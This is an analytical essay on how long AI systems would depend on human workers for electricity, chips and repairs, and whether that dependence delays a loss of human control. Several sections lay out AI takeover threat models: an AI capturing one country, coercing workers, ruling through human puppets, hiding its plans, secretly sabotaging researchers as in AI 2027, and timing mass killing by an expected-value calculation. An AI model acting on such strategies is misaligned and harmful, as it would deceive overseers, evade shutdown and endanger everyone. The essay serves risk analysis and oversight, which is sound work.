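Coercion has produced skilled work. The Soviet Union made imprisoned engineers work in special design bureaus, and Andrei Tupolev designed a successful bomber in one of them. But some of the forced labourers who built V-2 rockets for Germany sabotaged the parts, and people who knew they were building their own replacements would have a strong reason to do the same. An AI system could make sabotage harder by watching every worker through a camera, but it would have trouble detecting faults that cameras cannot see, such as a slightly loose bolt.

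An AI system that controlled a government could coerce many more people than it could alone. It could conscript workers, direct electricity to data centres and use the police against anyone who refused. Binder notes that rulers with oil revenues can already ignore their citizens, and argues that full automation could put every government in that position. Until then, a captured government would still need its people to work. It would also need foreign suppliers, because no country produces all the chips and chip-making equipment in the supply chain. The AI system would therefore have to keep the country trading or capture more than one country.

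### How many people would be enough

The number of people AI needs depends partly on how one counts them. The world's power industry employs roughly 20 million people, and data centres of all kinds use around 2 percent of its electricity, so their proportional share would be about 400,000 workers. But a grid cut to a fiftieth of its normal size would need more than a fiftieth of its staff, because people would still have to look after each line and substation that remained in use. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI, but does not specify which count she means.

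Cotra thinks the number of people needed could fall to thousands even if an AI civilisation needed millions of bodies, because nearly all of them could be robots. The people would do the leftover odd jobs. In their conversation, Lee objected that such jobs are spread all over the world. For example, people climb telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables and crawl through narrow spaces to connect them, and a person at one site cannot do the work left over at another.

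Suppose, for example, that 20 million people work at 100,000 sites, 200 at each, and machines take over 99 percent of every job. The remaining work adds up to 200,000 full-time jobs, or two per site. But if that work comes up unpredictably, each site needs someone available day and night. Covering all 168 hours of the week takes about five people per site, allowing for holidays and illness.

| Where the remaining work is and who can do it | People needed |
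|---|---|
| All in one place, at predictable times | 200,000 |
| 100,000 sites, one person always on hand at each | 500,000 |
| 100,000 sites, four different specialists always on hand at each | 2 million |
| The same four specialists, shared by five neighbouring sites | 400,000 |
| 1 million smaller sites, one person always on hand at each | 5 million |

Scattering the work can therefore raise the number from 200,000 to 5 million, even though machines do 99 percent of each job either way. Remote control would not help much, because AI can already do the thinking during the period of dependence. The remaining tasks are those the robots' bodies cannot do, whoever controls them.

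Stockpiles would help more. If machines did 99.9 percent of the work, about four person-days of human work a month would remain at each site. With enough spare parts and materials, a site could keep running with one visit a month from a crew of four, lasting one day. If each crew visited fifteen sites a month, about 27,000 people could cover all 100,000. The total would fall to Cotra's thousands only with still more automation or far fewer sites. It would rise to Lee's tens of millions only with much less automation, or with work even more scattered than in the last row of the table. Neither Cotra nor Lee calculated a figure from a list of sites and tasks.

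The workers would also need food, housing and medical care. If supporting each worker takes half of another person's labour, and those people need support in turn, then each original worker requires 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, or two people in total. AI would have to keep part of the consumer economy going for as long as it needed human workers.

### How small the industry could be

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the smallest industrial base that could sustain AI. Cotra's proposed map of the work behind AI would be the obvious starting point for one.

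An industry that ran without people could be much smaller than today's economy. Binder estimates that people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and machines would not need most of that. In his model, which includes short construction delays, removing offices and other costs of employing people raises the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88 a year.

The industry would not need to make many chips either. If 9 percent of a stock of 7 million AI processors failed each year, it would need 630,000 replacements a year. A standard wafer fits about sixty processors the size of Nvidia's H100. If only half of them worked, 21,000 wafers would be enough, and a single large chip factory can process about that many in a month. The processors would also need memory chips from a similar plant. Running all 7 million would take roughly 10 gigawatts, about as much as ten large nuclear reactors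 produce and about 0.3 percent of the world's average electricity use.

Making fewer chips does not greatly reduce the number of different things a chip factory needs. It needs the same valves, lenses and purified gases whether it makes a thousand processors or a million, and ASML, which makes lithography machines for these factories, alone buys from thousands of suppliers. *Quantifying Systemic Vulnerability in the Foundation Model Industry* (Pirrone, Fricano and Fazio, 2025) treats AI production as an "O-ring" process, in which plenty of one input cannot make up for the lack of another. It counts semiconductors, energy, talent, capital and training data among the inputs that companies need at the same time. An AI population that only wanted to keep existing models running would not need new training data, but it would still need chips and energy.

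The size of the smallest base therefore depends mainly on how many kinds of machine it must contain and how small each one can be. A reader who commented on *The AI Industrial Explosion* had studied a machine shop that could duplicate itself with human staff. He estimated that it would double its equipment in about a year at normal size, or in about five weeks if it ran day and night, used less durable machines and built everything at a fifth of the size. Reducing the size helps because many industrial processes run faster in smaller machinery, though he acknowledged that ovens and electric motors are exceptions. His estimate also leaves out the hardest part of the problem, because a machine shop buys its metal and makes no chips.

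An AI population that did not have to compete on price could replace some large plants with small, inefficient ones. It could make chemicals in batches, or use one slow machine where a company would install fifty fast ones. To find out how far this could go, someone would have to trace a processor back through every material and machine used to make it, then do the same for those machines until no new materials or machines turned up. At each step, they would need to check whether a simpler method would work and what people still did by hand.

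## Biological and molecular replicators as a shorter route

Even the smallest industrial base for AI would include mines, power plants and chip factories. An AI system far more capable than people might be able to do without most of these by designing replicators the size of living cells, which would feed on common materials and build whatever the AI needed. Replicators this small are possible, since algae already copy themselves using sunlight, often in less than a day.

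Cotra described to Lee a second route to self-sufficiency, separate from humanoid robots. She imagined very intelligent AI systems in a data centre directing people and robots in biology laboratories to produce tiny, partly biological machines that could multiply. She thought it plausible that this would happen before ordinary robots made AI self-sufficient. She found it hard to argue that the probability was very low, but she did not estimate it.

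### Drexler's case

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed molecular machines in a 1981 paper and developed the idea in two books, *Engines of Creation* (1986) and *Nanosystems* (1992). He started from the fact that cells already contain such machines. A ribosome, for example, follows genetic instructions to link small molecules into a protein. Drexler thought engineers could build machines that also followed instructions but worked with stiffer materials, such as diamond. These machines would press reactive molecules together at exactly the right place, a process called mechanosynthesis.

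One machine of this kind would be too slow to make anything large. If it added a million atoms a second, it would take about 1.6 billion years to make a gram of diamond. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler proposed that the machines copy themselves first. A machine of a billion atoms could copy itself in 1,000 seconds, so after ten hours there would be about 69 billion of them. By 2004 he was arguing that manufacturers would not need free-moving replicators, since stationary factories full of molecular machines could do the same work.

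The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the idea to AI in *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), where he claims that a sufficiently intelligent system with a modest connection to the outside world could easily gain overwhelming capabilities "independent of human infrastructure". His example is Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, which he treats as a minimum because the system might find something better.

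Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue this at greater length in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that evolution is a poor way to design things because it proceeds by small changes, nearly all of which must be useful on their own. It also builds mostly with proteins, whose folded shapes depend on weak forces. Engineers can plan ahead and use stronger materials, which is why aircraft can carry ten thousand times as much as birds. Their best guess is that a superintelligent AI could develop this technology, but they say their book's argument does not depend on it.

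One of their examples of evolution's limits is that freely rotating parts have appeared only three times. *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*, a critique of Yudkowsky's views, lists several more kinds of rotating protein and argues that rotation is rare because cells seldom have a use for it. If so, the fact that a design is missing from nature is only weak evidence that engineers could improve on nature by using it. However, evolution has not tested designs for building power stations, because no cell has ever benefited from being able to build one.

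### How fast living things multiply

Forethought expects nanotechnology to be the last stage of an industrial explosion, after robot factories. It uses living things to estimate how fast the machines might eventually multiply. Small replicators can absorb materials faster because they have more surface for their mass.

| Organism | Doubling time in good conditions | What it shows | What it leaves open |
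|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria | Ten minutes to a day | Chemistry allows very fast self-replication | Whether anything so simple could build complex machines |
| Fruit flies | Days | Replicators with brains and senses can multiply quickly | Whether they could be strong and clever enough for industrial work |
| Rats | About six weeks | Stronger animals with larger brains can still multiply quickly | Whether they could make tools, metals or chips |

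*Vibrio natriegens* takes ten minutes to divide, *E. coli* twenty, and the bacterium that causes tuberculosis 24 hours, according to Asimov Press' *Breaking the Speed Limit on Cell Division*. *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?* (2025) argues that the laws of physics limit how fast chemical replicators can double, and that fundamental constants are enough to estimate the limit. Drexler's replication time of 1,000 seconds, or nearly seventeen minutes, is longer than *V. natriegens* needs, so it is realistic for a replicator, but this does not show that a machine made of diamond could achieve it.

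Forethought acknowledges that bacteria, and perhaps fruit flies, are too limited to rebuild an economy. It suggests that simple replicators might multiply first, then stop and build increasingly complex machines, either by instinct or on instructions from AI. No known organism does this. Rats and flies also fall short of closure, because they eat food that other organisms have made.

Humans are the only organisms known to have built an industrial economy, and even the fastest-growing human populations take close to twenty years to double. Machines could presumably double faster, since they would not need years to grow up and learn. Still, larger and more sophisticated animals generally reproduce more slowly, and nobody knows whether a machine with the abilities of a person could reproduce as fast as a fly.

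Forethought also extrapolates from the way industrial costs fall with experience. It calculates that 5 percent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion humanoid robots, about a billion times the number built by the time it published the estimate. If the trend held until then, the doubling time would fall from a year to a few days on cautious assumptions, a few hours on middling ones and less than a second on aggressive ones. No robot could be built in less than a second, so the trend would have to break down at some point. Forethought puts the shortest doubling time at days or weeks.

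Solar-powered replicators would also slow down as they became crowded. Each must collect enough energy to build its copy, and *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* calls the time this takes the energy payback time. A square metre in a sunny place receives about 17 megajoules a day. If algae store 2 percent of this, and a kilogram of dry algae contains 20 megajoules, they can add 17 grams a day. A layer weighing 17 grams could double in a day, but a layer ten times as heavy would need ten days. More efficient machines could form a heavier layer before slowing down, but they too would eventually have to spread to new ground to keep doubling.

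### Smalley's objection

Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize, argued that Drexler's machines were chemically impossible. He wrote in *Scientific American* in 2001 that perhaps a dozen nearby atoms affect how a reaction turns out. A machine would need a dozen tiny fingers to control them all, and because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit. They would also be too sticky, since an atom that had bonded to a finger might not come off.

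Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would hold a reactive molecule and bring it to the right spot, where ordinary chemical forces would complete the reaction. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, work in much the same way without gripping every atom.

In a published exchange of letters in 2003, Smalley answered that enzymes need water, and that chemistry in water cannot produce things like steel or silicon chips. He asked what other chemistry Drexler had in mind, if any. Drexler said his machines would control reactions by positioning molecules mechanically, without enzymes or water. Smalley insisted that pushing two molecules together would rarely produce the intended reaction.

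Smalley's first objection fails as a general argument, because it would also rule out ribosomes. He overstated the second too, since chemists had already made some enzymes work in liquids other than water. But he was right that living cells are evidence only for the kinds of chemistry they use, so they don't show that a machine can assemble diamond in a vacuum. A US National Research Council committee concluded in 2006 that nobody could reliably predict which reactions such machines could carry out, how fast they would be or how many errors they would make, and it recommended experiments.

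### Attempts to work with diamond

*Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), an essay by a computational physicist, describes an attempt to develop molecular factories. Freitas and Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration in the early 2000s and hoped to have the factories on sale by 2030. Almost all its work was theoretical. One study simulated a tool meant to leave a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The atoms were more stable attached to the tool, and in four out of five simulated attempts they came away with it, which is very close to Smalley's problem of sticky fingers. A later, more detailed simulation had a reported success rate of 100%, which the physicist finds hard to believe.

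Only one laboratory team joined the project, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. It spent ten months on diamond and obtained a few blurred images of the surface. Without clear images, researchers could not have told whether they had placed an atom correctly. The team switched to silicon, which is easier to prepare, and flipped a tiny mechanical switch on its surface. The essay reports finding hardly any work on diamond assembly after 2013.

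Researchers have had more success with other molecular machines. They have folded DNA into boxes and other shapes, and have built a molecular arm that picks up a smaller molecule and puts it down elsewhere. But the arm moves only when somebody changes the acidity of the liquid around it, and no machine of this kind makes its own parts. Moriarty said in 2023 that nobody had yet used a microscope's probe to assemble even a simple three-dimensional structure from atoms, 33 years after researchers at IBM first arranged atoms on a surface.

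The essay's author guesses that molecular factories are at least sixty years away at the current pace, if they are possible at all. Earlier forecasts were much too optimistic. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected the technology by 2010 at the latest.

One reader of the essay replied that these forecasts were about human researchers, and that the important question was what a million superintelligent AI systems could do in a few years. He gave them about a 50 percent chance of producing some sort of powerful molecular factory, which he admitted was a guess, but only about 5 percent that it would use diamond. The essay's author was more than 95 percent confident that something more impressive than bacteria could replicate itself if designers could choose any material. Both thought that diamond was unlikely and that better replicators were possible, but they disagreed mainly about how quickly AI could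 find one.

Another reader pointed out that the machines would have relied on diamond's stiffness to place atoms precisely. Softer machines made without diamond would work more like cells, in which molecules drift, steps sometimes fail and other machinery has to repair the damage. They might be easier to make but less able to build things that cells cannot.

### The time experiments take

Even a very intelligent designer would have to test its designs. According to the essay, exact calculations of how atoms behave are too difficult for all but tiny systems. Researchers instead use approximations, which can take days or weeks on a supercomputer and still need checking in the laboratory. An AI that relied on people to do the experiments would have to work at their pace, and people would have to build an automated laboratory before it could use one.

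Yudkowsky replies in *AGI Ruin* that critics have underestimated what computers can work out. They used to doubt that even a superintelligent AI could predict how proteins fold, but in 2020 the AI system AlphaFold 2 largely solved that problem for individual proteins. This is a good example of calculation replacing experiments. However, AlphaFold 2 learned from well over 100,000 structures that scientists had determined over about fifty years, and nobody has a similar collection of working molecular factories.

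Biologists' attempts to simplify a cell suggest that experiments would still matter. In 2016 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute reported a bacterium with only 473 genes, fewer than any other organism known to grow on its own in the laboratory. Their first design, based largely on existing knowledge of biology, did not produce a living cell. They succeeded after further rounds of testing, but still did not know what roughly a third of the genes did. Better AI could probably have made some of those rounds unnecessary, but the team started with a natural bacterium and was only removing genes from it.

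As in a chip factory, the delay depends largely on how many experiments must wait for the results of earlier ones. If each round takes two weeks, 50 rounds take about two years and 500 take about 19 years. Rounds can be shorter in biology than in chip-making, because many bacteria grow overnight, while a wafer takes months to make.

Lee suspects that this route could take decades. He compares it to flight, where engineers can build aircraft that outperform birds in some respects but are nowhere near building an artificial bird that can land on a branch and use as little energy as a real one. Human bodies likewise repair themselves in ways that no manufactured robot can match, and copying this might require a completely different kind of technology. He still thinks that enough intelligent AI would probably find a way.

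Cotra thinks systems far more intelligent than people might make such discoveries much faster. Nobody knows how many rounds of testing they would need, so both views remain plausible. But this route would shorten the period of dependence only if AI far surpassed human ability soon after matching it.

### Replicators that could replace industry

Fast replicators would not make AI independent unless they also supplied computing, power and tools. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* makes this point about computing. An AI that had spread replicators worldwide but still ran in a few data centres would depend on those buildings and the electricity grid.

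The essay also states that AI could not move its computations into programmed organisms. This claim may be too strong, because a human brain does a lot of thinking on about 20 watts. But current AI models rely on the precise arithmetic of chips, and nobody knows how to run them on living cells.

Existing organisms would be a poor source of electricity too. If algae stored 2 percent of the sunlight they received and a power station turned a third of that energy into electricity, supplying a one-gigawatt data centre would take about 750 square kilometres of ponds, compared with around 25 square kilometres of solar panels. Something would also have to harvest and dry the algae, and run and repair the power station.

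Biological replicators could be useful even if they did only some of the work. Mining companies already use bacteria to extract copper from poor ore, and self-healing tissue might solve some of the problems with robot hands. Each such advance would remove some human jobs from the network, but the network would still have to make chips.

Drexler's machines would in principle supply everything an AI needs. *Nanosystems* describes computers made from sliding diamond rods, a design he chose because it was easier to analyse than an electronic one. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that molecular replicators could join together and build large structures, including power plants. Computers made largely of carbon are possible. In 2019 engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a simple processor with more than 14,000 carbon-nanotube transistors. But they made it with standard chip-making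 techniques, and it was far simpler than an AI processor.

The strongest evidence for this route therefore comes from organisms that could not replace industry. The machines that could do so have been calculated but not built. Intermediate replicators might supply electricity and repairs but not chips. An AI population could use them to keep its existing processors running, possibly for decades if the chips failed as slowly as Titan's, while it worked out how to make new ones.

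## Whether dependence on people delays a loss of control

An AI population that could keep its processors running for decades but could not make new ones would have a practical reason to keep chip-makers alive. AI Impacts generalizes this to argue that an AI system would be foolish to kill everyone. But that is an argument about extinction, and people could lose control of AI long before then.

### The self-defeat argument

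AI Impacts was responding to Yudkowsky's claim in *AGI Ruin* that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. It points out that both sides can lose a conflict. The argument has four steps:

1. AI systems need electricity and chips, and the equipment that supplies both wears out.
2. People do essential work at many stages of making and repairing that equipment.
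3. An AI system that tries to take over the world presumably has long-term goals, which it can pursue only if it survives.
4. If it killed everyone before it could do their work, it would eventually stop running and fail to achieve those goals.

One objection is that the AI system could work out how to do everything itself. AI Impacts accepts that it might, but replies that the system would be risking its future on skills it had never tried. Robots with excellent hands would not remove this risk, since most people have hands that could do any manual job but still have to learn each job.

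The AI system could practise first. AI Impacts replies that an AI system making chips or running its own power grid would be much easier to notice than one lying about its aims. It also warns that people might request the practice themselves, for example by asking an AI system to design self-copying space probes. A more ordinary request would be to run a chip factory, which companies already want to automate. An AI system that did this for a paying customer would be practising in full view, and few people would be alarmed.

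An AI system could also try to persuade or enslave the people who have the skills until it had learned the skills itself. AI Impacts thinks this would be difficult because the workers are scattered around the world and may have very different political views. However, companies already get these people to cooperate by paying them, so an AI system that controlled the companies would not need to win over each worker.

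An AI system might also not care whether it survived. AI Impacts replies that a system without long-term goals would have less reason to seize power or kill anyone. It acknowledges that some human murderers also kill themselves, but considers this a smaller problem than killing to gain power.

This reply does not cover an AI system that has dangerous goals but plans badly. The post also appeared on LessWrong, an online forum, as *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI stands for transformative AI). One reader there imagined a successor to ChaosGPT, a 2023 program that somebody had instructed to destroy humanity. The successor causes a catastrophe by seizing computers and power supplies without thinking about the consequences. When it later needs maintenance, nobody is left to do it. The self-defeat argument does not apply to a system like this, since dependence on people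 would deter it only if it took that dependence into account.

A reader of the original post complained that AI Impacts had never tried to solve the problem from the AI system's side. The reader wrote that an AI system would obviously need people for more than zero days, and that the interesting question is how much longer.

Several people on LessWrong considered the AI system's options. One thought that a system capable of killing everyone in an instant would already have made itself independent, because such a good planner would not overlook its power supply. Another expected the easiest route to independence to involve keeping some people alive, possibly for several human generations. On either view, a competent AI system would avoid killing people while it still needed them, so people would survive for a while, though they might not be in charge.

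The research organisation RAND studied the same problem as a question about extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, RAND scientist Michael Vermeer argues that wiping out humanity would be harder than many people suppose. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports his conclusion that an AI system could do it only if it had extinction as a goal, controlled the means to cause it, persuaded people to help without being caught, and kept operating after society collapsed.

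The last requirement is less demanding than self-sufficiency. The Sociable reports that after a pandemic, for example, an AI system would have to find and kill isolated groups of survivors. This might take years, but stocks of chips and solar panels could keep the system running that long. An AI system indifferent to its own future could therefore cause human extinction before it could operate without people.

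### Three dates

Suppose that AI systems eventually take over from people completely. They would pass three milestones, possibly many years apart.

AI systems might become able to hold control while people still worked for them. They would make the important decisions, which nobody could reverse, but people would still repair power lines and maintain chip factories. AI would become self-sufficient when machines could do all of this work. It might become able to survive human extinction before or after that point.

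AIs might be able to survive human extinction before they are self-sufficient. A population with robots, solar panels and plenty of spare chips could keep running while it rebuilt the missing industries, though it would risk running out of chips before it learned to make more. On the other hand, a self-sufficient population might not survive a war that killed all humans, since the same weapons could destroy its factories. Cotra's test excludes this risk because it assumes that all humans suddenly die and the machines are left untouched.

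Dependence on people by definition delays AI's self-sufficiency, and it probably delays when AI could kill everyone without endangering itself. But it does not necessarily delay when AI could take control. Partly for this reason, Cotra warns in Planned Obsolescence against waiting for an obviously self-sufficient AI population before putting safety measures in place.

A simple calculation shows why an AI system might separate taking control from killing people. Suppose it would have a 30 percent chance of surviving if it killed everyone now, and a 95 percent chance if it waited ten years for better robots. If people had a constant chance *r* of stopping it each year, waiting would be the better choice as long as

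0.95(1 − *r*)^10 > 0.3

which holds if *r* is less than about 11 percent. If the risk were 20 percent a year, waiting would be a mistake. But the AI system could reduce the risk by taking control of the government and the police, and it would not lose its workers by doing so. Needing people would then be a reason to leave them alive, and the danger of being stopped would be a reason to take power from them early.

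Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues, in reply to RAND, that an AI system with secure control could wait. People would probably never regain control once they lost it, so the AI system would have billions of years to carry out any further plan. People could therefore live under AI control for a long time while the AI system still depended on them.

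### Rulers who need their subjects

Human rulers have always depended on the people they rule. In the early twentieth century, about a thousand senior officials of the Indian Civil Service, most of them British, governed some 300 million people. They relied on Indian soldiers, police officers, clerks and taxpayers, and could not have stayed in power if all these people had refused to cooperate. Gandhi began a national campaign of non-cooperation in 1920, but India did not become independent until 1947.

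This kind of power is hard to use because people have to act together. A clerk who resigns alone loses a salary, and somebody else takes the job. A government can also reward those who cooperate and punish those who organise. An AI system could use the same methods, and might be better at spotting organisers early.

Subjects do have some influence, however. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and those people can refuse orders. In December 1989 the Romanian army stopped defending Nicolae Ceaușescu and joined the uprising, and he lost power within a day.

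An AI system might stop needing soldiers and police long before it stops needing technicians. Armed drones already exist in large numbers, and software can watch cameras and read messages, but nobody has a robot that can maintain a lithography machine. If AI replaced soldiers and police first, technicians could still go on strike, but there would be no human army that might change sides to support them, which would leave them in a worse position than most subjects in history.

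In other ways an AI ruler would be weaker than a human one. It would have no recognised right to govern, so it would probably have to rule through people who had one. It would also be vulnerable to people bombing or disconnecting the data centres it ran on, at least until it had spread to enough of them to survive such attacks.

The comparison also fails because a king will keep needing farmers, which gives him a lasting interest in keeping them alive and reasonably healthy, while an AI system that was building robots would expect to need its workers only until the robots were ready. Workers who understood this would have a strong reason to strike immediately, so the AI system would have a reason to keep its plans secret.

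### Capturing one country first

*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes a takeover by an AI that is not vastly more intelligent than people and has no molecular machines. The AI takes power in one country, builds a robot industry there, and only then attacks everyone else with biological weapons, nuclear weapons and drones.

The AI system could gain power by secretly advising an elected politician, through a computerised system of government, or by arranging a military coup. It would rule through human puppets because nobody would knowingly accept its rule. In the essay, it starts with one country because governments differ so much that a method suited to North Korea would not work in the United States, and because capturing many governments at once would be difficult to coordinate.

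Robots would then build more robots, including humanoids to operate machinery designed for people. The essay suggests that this might take about a year and that chip factories would be the main difficulty. It also says the new industry would have to become comparable in size to the world economy and include secret data centres and enough independent robots to survive retaliation.

One year seems far too short for this. A country with a tenth of the world's industry would have to double its output about 3.3 times to match the present world total, which would take more than three years if output doubled every year. Binder calculates that an automated economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. At that rate, the country would need about five and a half years. An AI population that wanted only to survive could manage with a much smaller industry, but it would still need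 the complete chip supply chain.

According to the essay, the AI system would be most vulnerable during this construction period. Other countries might notice the build-up and attack. The AI system might build underground to avoid notice, but then it could not use sunlight for energy. The delay would also give other AI systems time to capture countries of their own.

Trade would be another weakness, because the AI system would have to keep buying chips and chip-making equipment from countries it intended to attack. The suppliers would be outside its control and could stop selling. If foreign governments realised what was happening, dependence would protect people better in this situation than in a world that AI already controlled.

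The essay accepts that an AI system could rule the world without robots by enslaving people. The system would need robots only if it wanted to kill everyone and stay in power afterwards. So even in this scenario, where the attack must wait for the robots, part of humanity loses control at the first step.

### Building the robots in the open

In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a fictional American company called OpenBrain creates AI systems that secretly work against it. The story has two endings. In one, people slow down and keep control. In the other, they keep racing against China and lose control, and everyone is killed two and a half years later.

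| Time in the story | Who has power | Who does the physical work |
|---|---|---|
| December 2027 | People have what is probably their last plausible chance to keep control | People |
| 2028 | Officials almost always accept the AI system's recommendations | People under AI direction, and robots; factories make a million robots a month by the end of the year |
| Late 2029 | AI; human leaders and managers mostly pretend to do their jobs | Robots, although a few human industries still trade with them |
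| Mid-2030 | AI | Robots; the AI system kills nearly everyone with biological weapons |

At the end of 2027, the AI system could plausibly stage a coup, but people would still have a good chance of switching it off. It therefore decides to gain influence by giving politicians and generals excellent advice. The threat of being switched off changes how the AI system takes power but does not prevent it from doing so.

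In this scenario, the robot factories can be built openly because the American and Chinese governments want weapons, investors want profits, and displaced workers move to special economic zones for high pay. AI Impacts expected visible construction to warn people, but here people can see the factories and have been given a convincing reason to build them.

The schedule is very optimistic about robots. A million a month is 12 million a year, while Denain and Rivière considered 5 to 10 million humanoids a year plausible by the end of 2030. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the story's figure includes robots of all kinds and its factories are managed by superintelligent AI. But if the robots took ten years to build instead of two, the AI system would still have taken control in late 2027 and would just have to keep people working for longer.

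A longer wait would give people more chances to recover. If they had a 5 percent chance each year of discovering the truth and taking back power, their chance would be about 10 percent over two years and 40 percent over ten. In the story they hardly try, because the economy is booming, diseases are disappearing and the AI system has captured government and the media. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the plot would still make sense without superhuman persuasion, even if the AI system were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

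They also acknowledge that predicting the strategy of such a system is like predicting the moves of a much better chess player, and that AI might improve up to about five times faster or slower than in the story. Their scenario is useful mainly as an example of how AI could hold power while people still did essential work. It is not evidence that people would be so easy to reassure.

### Losing influence as work disappears

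People could also lose control without any AI system planning to take it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because governments and markets need human labour. If machines did the work, people would lose the influence that comes from their labour, and their votes and purchases would have less influence.

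For over a century, about 60 percent of American national income has gone to labour. Consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of the economy, and most people can spend because they earn. If AI took their jobs, companies would have less reason to produce what these people wanted unless someone gave them money to spend. Governments could do this by taxing AI companies and distributing the proceeds, but citizens would then rely on the state for income, and the state would no longer depend on them.

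Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people might be richer than ever but have less and less say over what the economy produces. In the absolute case, AI companies outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford even basic necessities.

Binder describes a similar change in politics. Governments have always needed citizens to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, and he believes this need has supported political accountability. He compares citizens to horses, which ploughed fields and carried cavalry until engines replaced them. With full automation, a ruler would no longer need citizens' taxes or military service.

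Oil states offer some evidence, since their governments can live on oil revenue instead of taxes. Many of them are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy when it discovered oil in 1969 and has remained one. Strong institutions can apparently survive a large income that does not come from taxpayers. However, Norway still needs people for its police, courts and army, so it is only a partial test of what would happen in an automated state.

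In these accounts, dependence delays a loss of control because people lose control as they stop being necessary. But they may lose it unevenly. During the period of dependence, AI can already do the work of officials, analysts and judges, while electricians and mechanics are still hard to replace. A government that taxed AI companies might stop needing most people as taxpayers while it still needed some of them to keep the electricity running.

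Even those workers could lose their bargaining power before machines replaced them. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages first rise as AI makes the economy more productive, then collapse before automation is complete. One possible reason is that people who have lost other jobs compete for the few that remain.

People might also lose the skills that make them useful. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and individuals to invest less in training for work that AI seems likely to take over. A young person may not want to spend ten years learning to service chip-making machines if robots are expected to be doing that work fifteen years from now. If many people skipped the training, the shortage of skilled workers would give companies another reason to automate, and people would find it harder to take the work back later.

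In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that this kind of scenario leaves out opposition. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the danger worse but none that would reduce it. People would interpret what was happening, form movements and resist. They might do so before AI was very powerful, because expecting an event can change behaviour. For example, a healthy bank can collapse if enough customers believe it is about to fail.

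Kulveit and colleagues briefly consider whether people would notice and organise. They reply that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, which would make resistance harder. Jedlička is right that the companies might not succeed, and a strike would be most effective while AI still needed workers. He expects opposition to make the future less predictable, with some trends reversing and others turning into serious conflict, but he does not claim that it would win.

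### What people could do with their leverage

Workers at different points in the supply chain have different kinds of power over AI. If grid operators disconnected a data centre, it would shut down within a day or two, when its generators ran out of fuel. A strike at a chip factory would slow AI's growth by preventing it from adding or replacing hardware, but existing data centres would keep running, possibly for many years.

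Using the faster method could hurt people too. If AI ran hospitals, payments and food deliveries, switching it off would cause immediate harm, and a general power cut would be worse. Large cities have only a few days of food in their shops. An AI system with its own solar panels and batteries might outlast a blackout that people could not tolerate. People would be in a stronger position if they could disconnect individual data centres and still run essential services without them.

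People would also need a reason to act, and an AI system that depended on them would have a strong incentive not to give them one. In *AI 2027*, researchers do catch the AI system sabotaging their work, but the evidence is circumstantial. People still do all the physical work at that point and could switch the system off, but a committee of company and government representatives votes 6 to 4 to keep using it, largely because a Chinese competitor is only two months behind.

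This competition could also shorten the period of dependence. Binder calculates that if an automated economy doubled every year, a country with a two-year lead would have four times the industrial output of its rival. It could build far more weapons without needing workers to make them or, eventually, soldiers to use them. A government that kept people in essential jobs for safety would worry about falling behind one that did not. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to face the same pressure, because those that insist on close human oversight would lose business to those that let AI decide.

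The remaining physical work would still give people a chance to watch for trouble. Cotra suggests looking for signs that an AI system is trying to become more self-sufficient, because even a present-day system that attempted a takeover would have to do so. Secret purchases of robots or power equipment would be much better evidence of this than another chip factory, which a company might build for ordinary commercial reasons.

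Extra time would be most useful before AI took control. If researchers found a dangerous flaw while people could still shut the system down, they could retrain it or return to an older model. After a takeover, AI might still need electricians for another twenty years, but researchers would no longer be free to decide what to do about the flaw.

Governments could try to prolong the dependence by requiring that humans do some essential step, such as the final assembly of lithography machines. Only one company, ASML, makes the most advanced type, so a rule could begin there. But every country able to develop a substitute would have to enforce the rule, and AI companies could stockpile machines before it took effect. The rule would also help only if the people doing the assembly, or their governments, remained free to stop the work.

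## Forecasts of when the dependence would end

Estimates of when AI will stop needing people range from the early 2030s to never. All of them are personal judgements, because nobody has built even a small industrial network that runs without human labour. Many widely quoted dates for human-level AI are not estimates of when this dependence would end.

### Ten years or fifty

In January 2026, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. She meant that if a plague killed all humans in early 2036, AI systems could probably carry on for centuries. Lee told her that twenty years was the shortest timeline that sounded plausible to him, and he gave it a less than 10 percent chance of happening by then. His median was fifty years, or about 2076, and he gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

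Despite the gap between these numbers, Cotra and Lee agree on a good deal. Lee would not be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years. He also accepts that once factories are producing good robots, growth in output and falls in cost are fairly predictable. Cotra asked him whether it would be right to extrapolate if robots had bodies as good as ours and production was doubling every year, from 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000. Lee's main reservation was about repair. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is not worth buying, and nobody can say when robots will stop breaking down that quickly.

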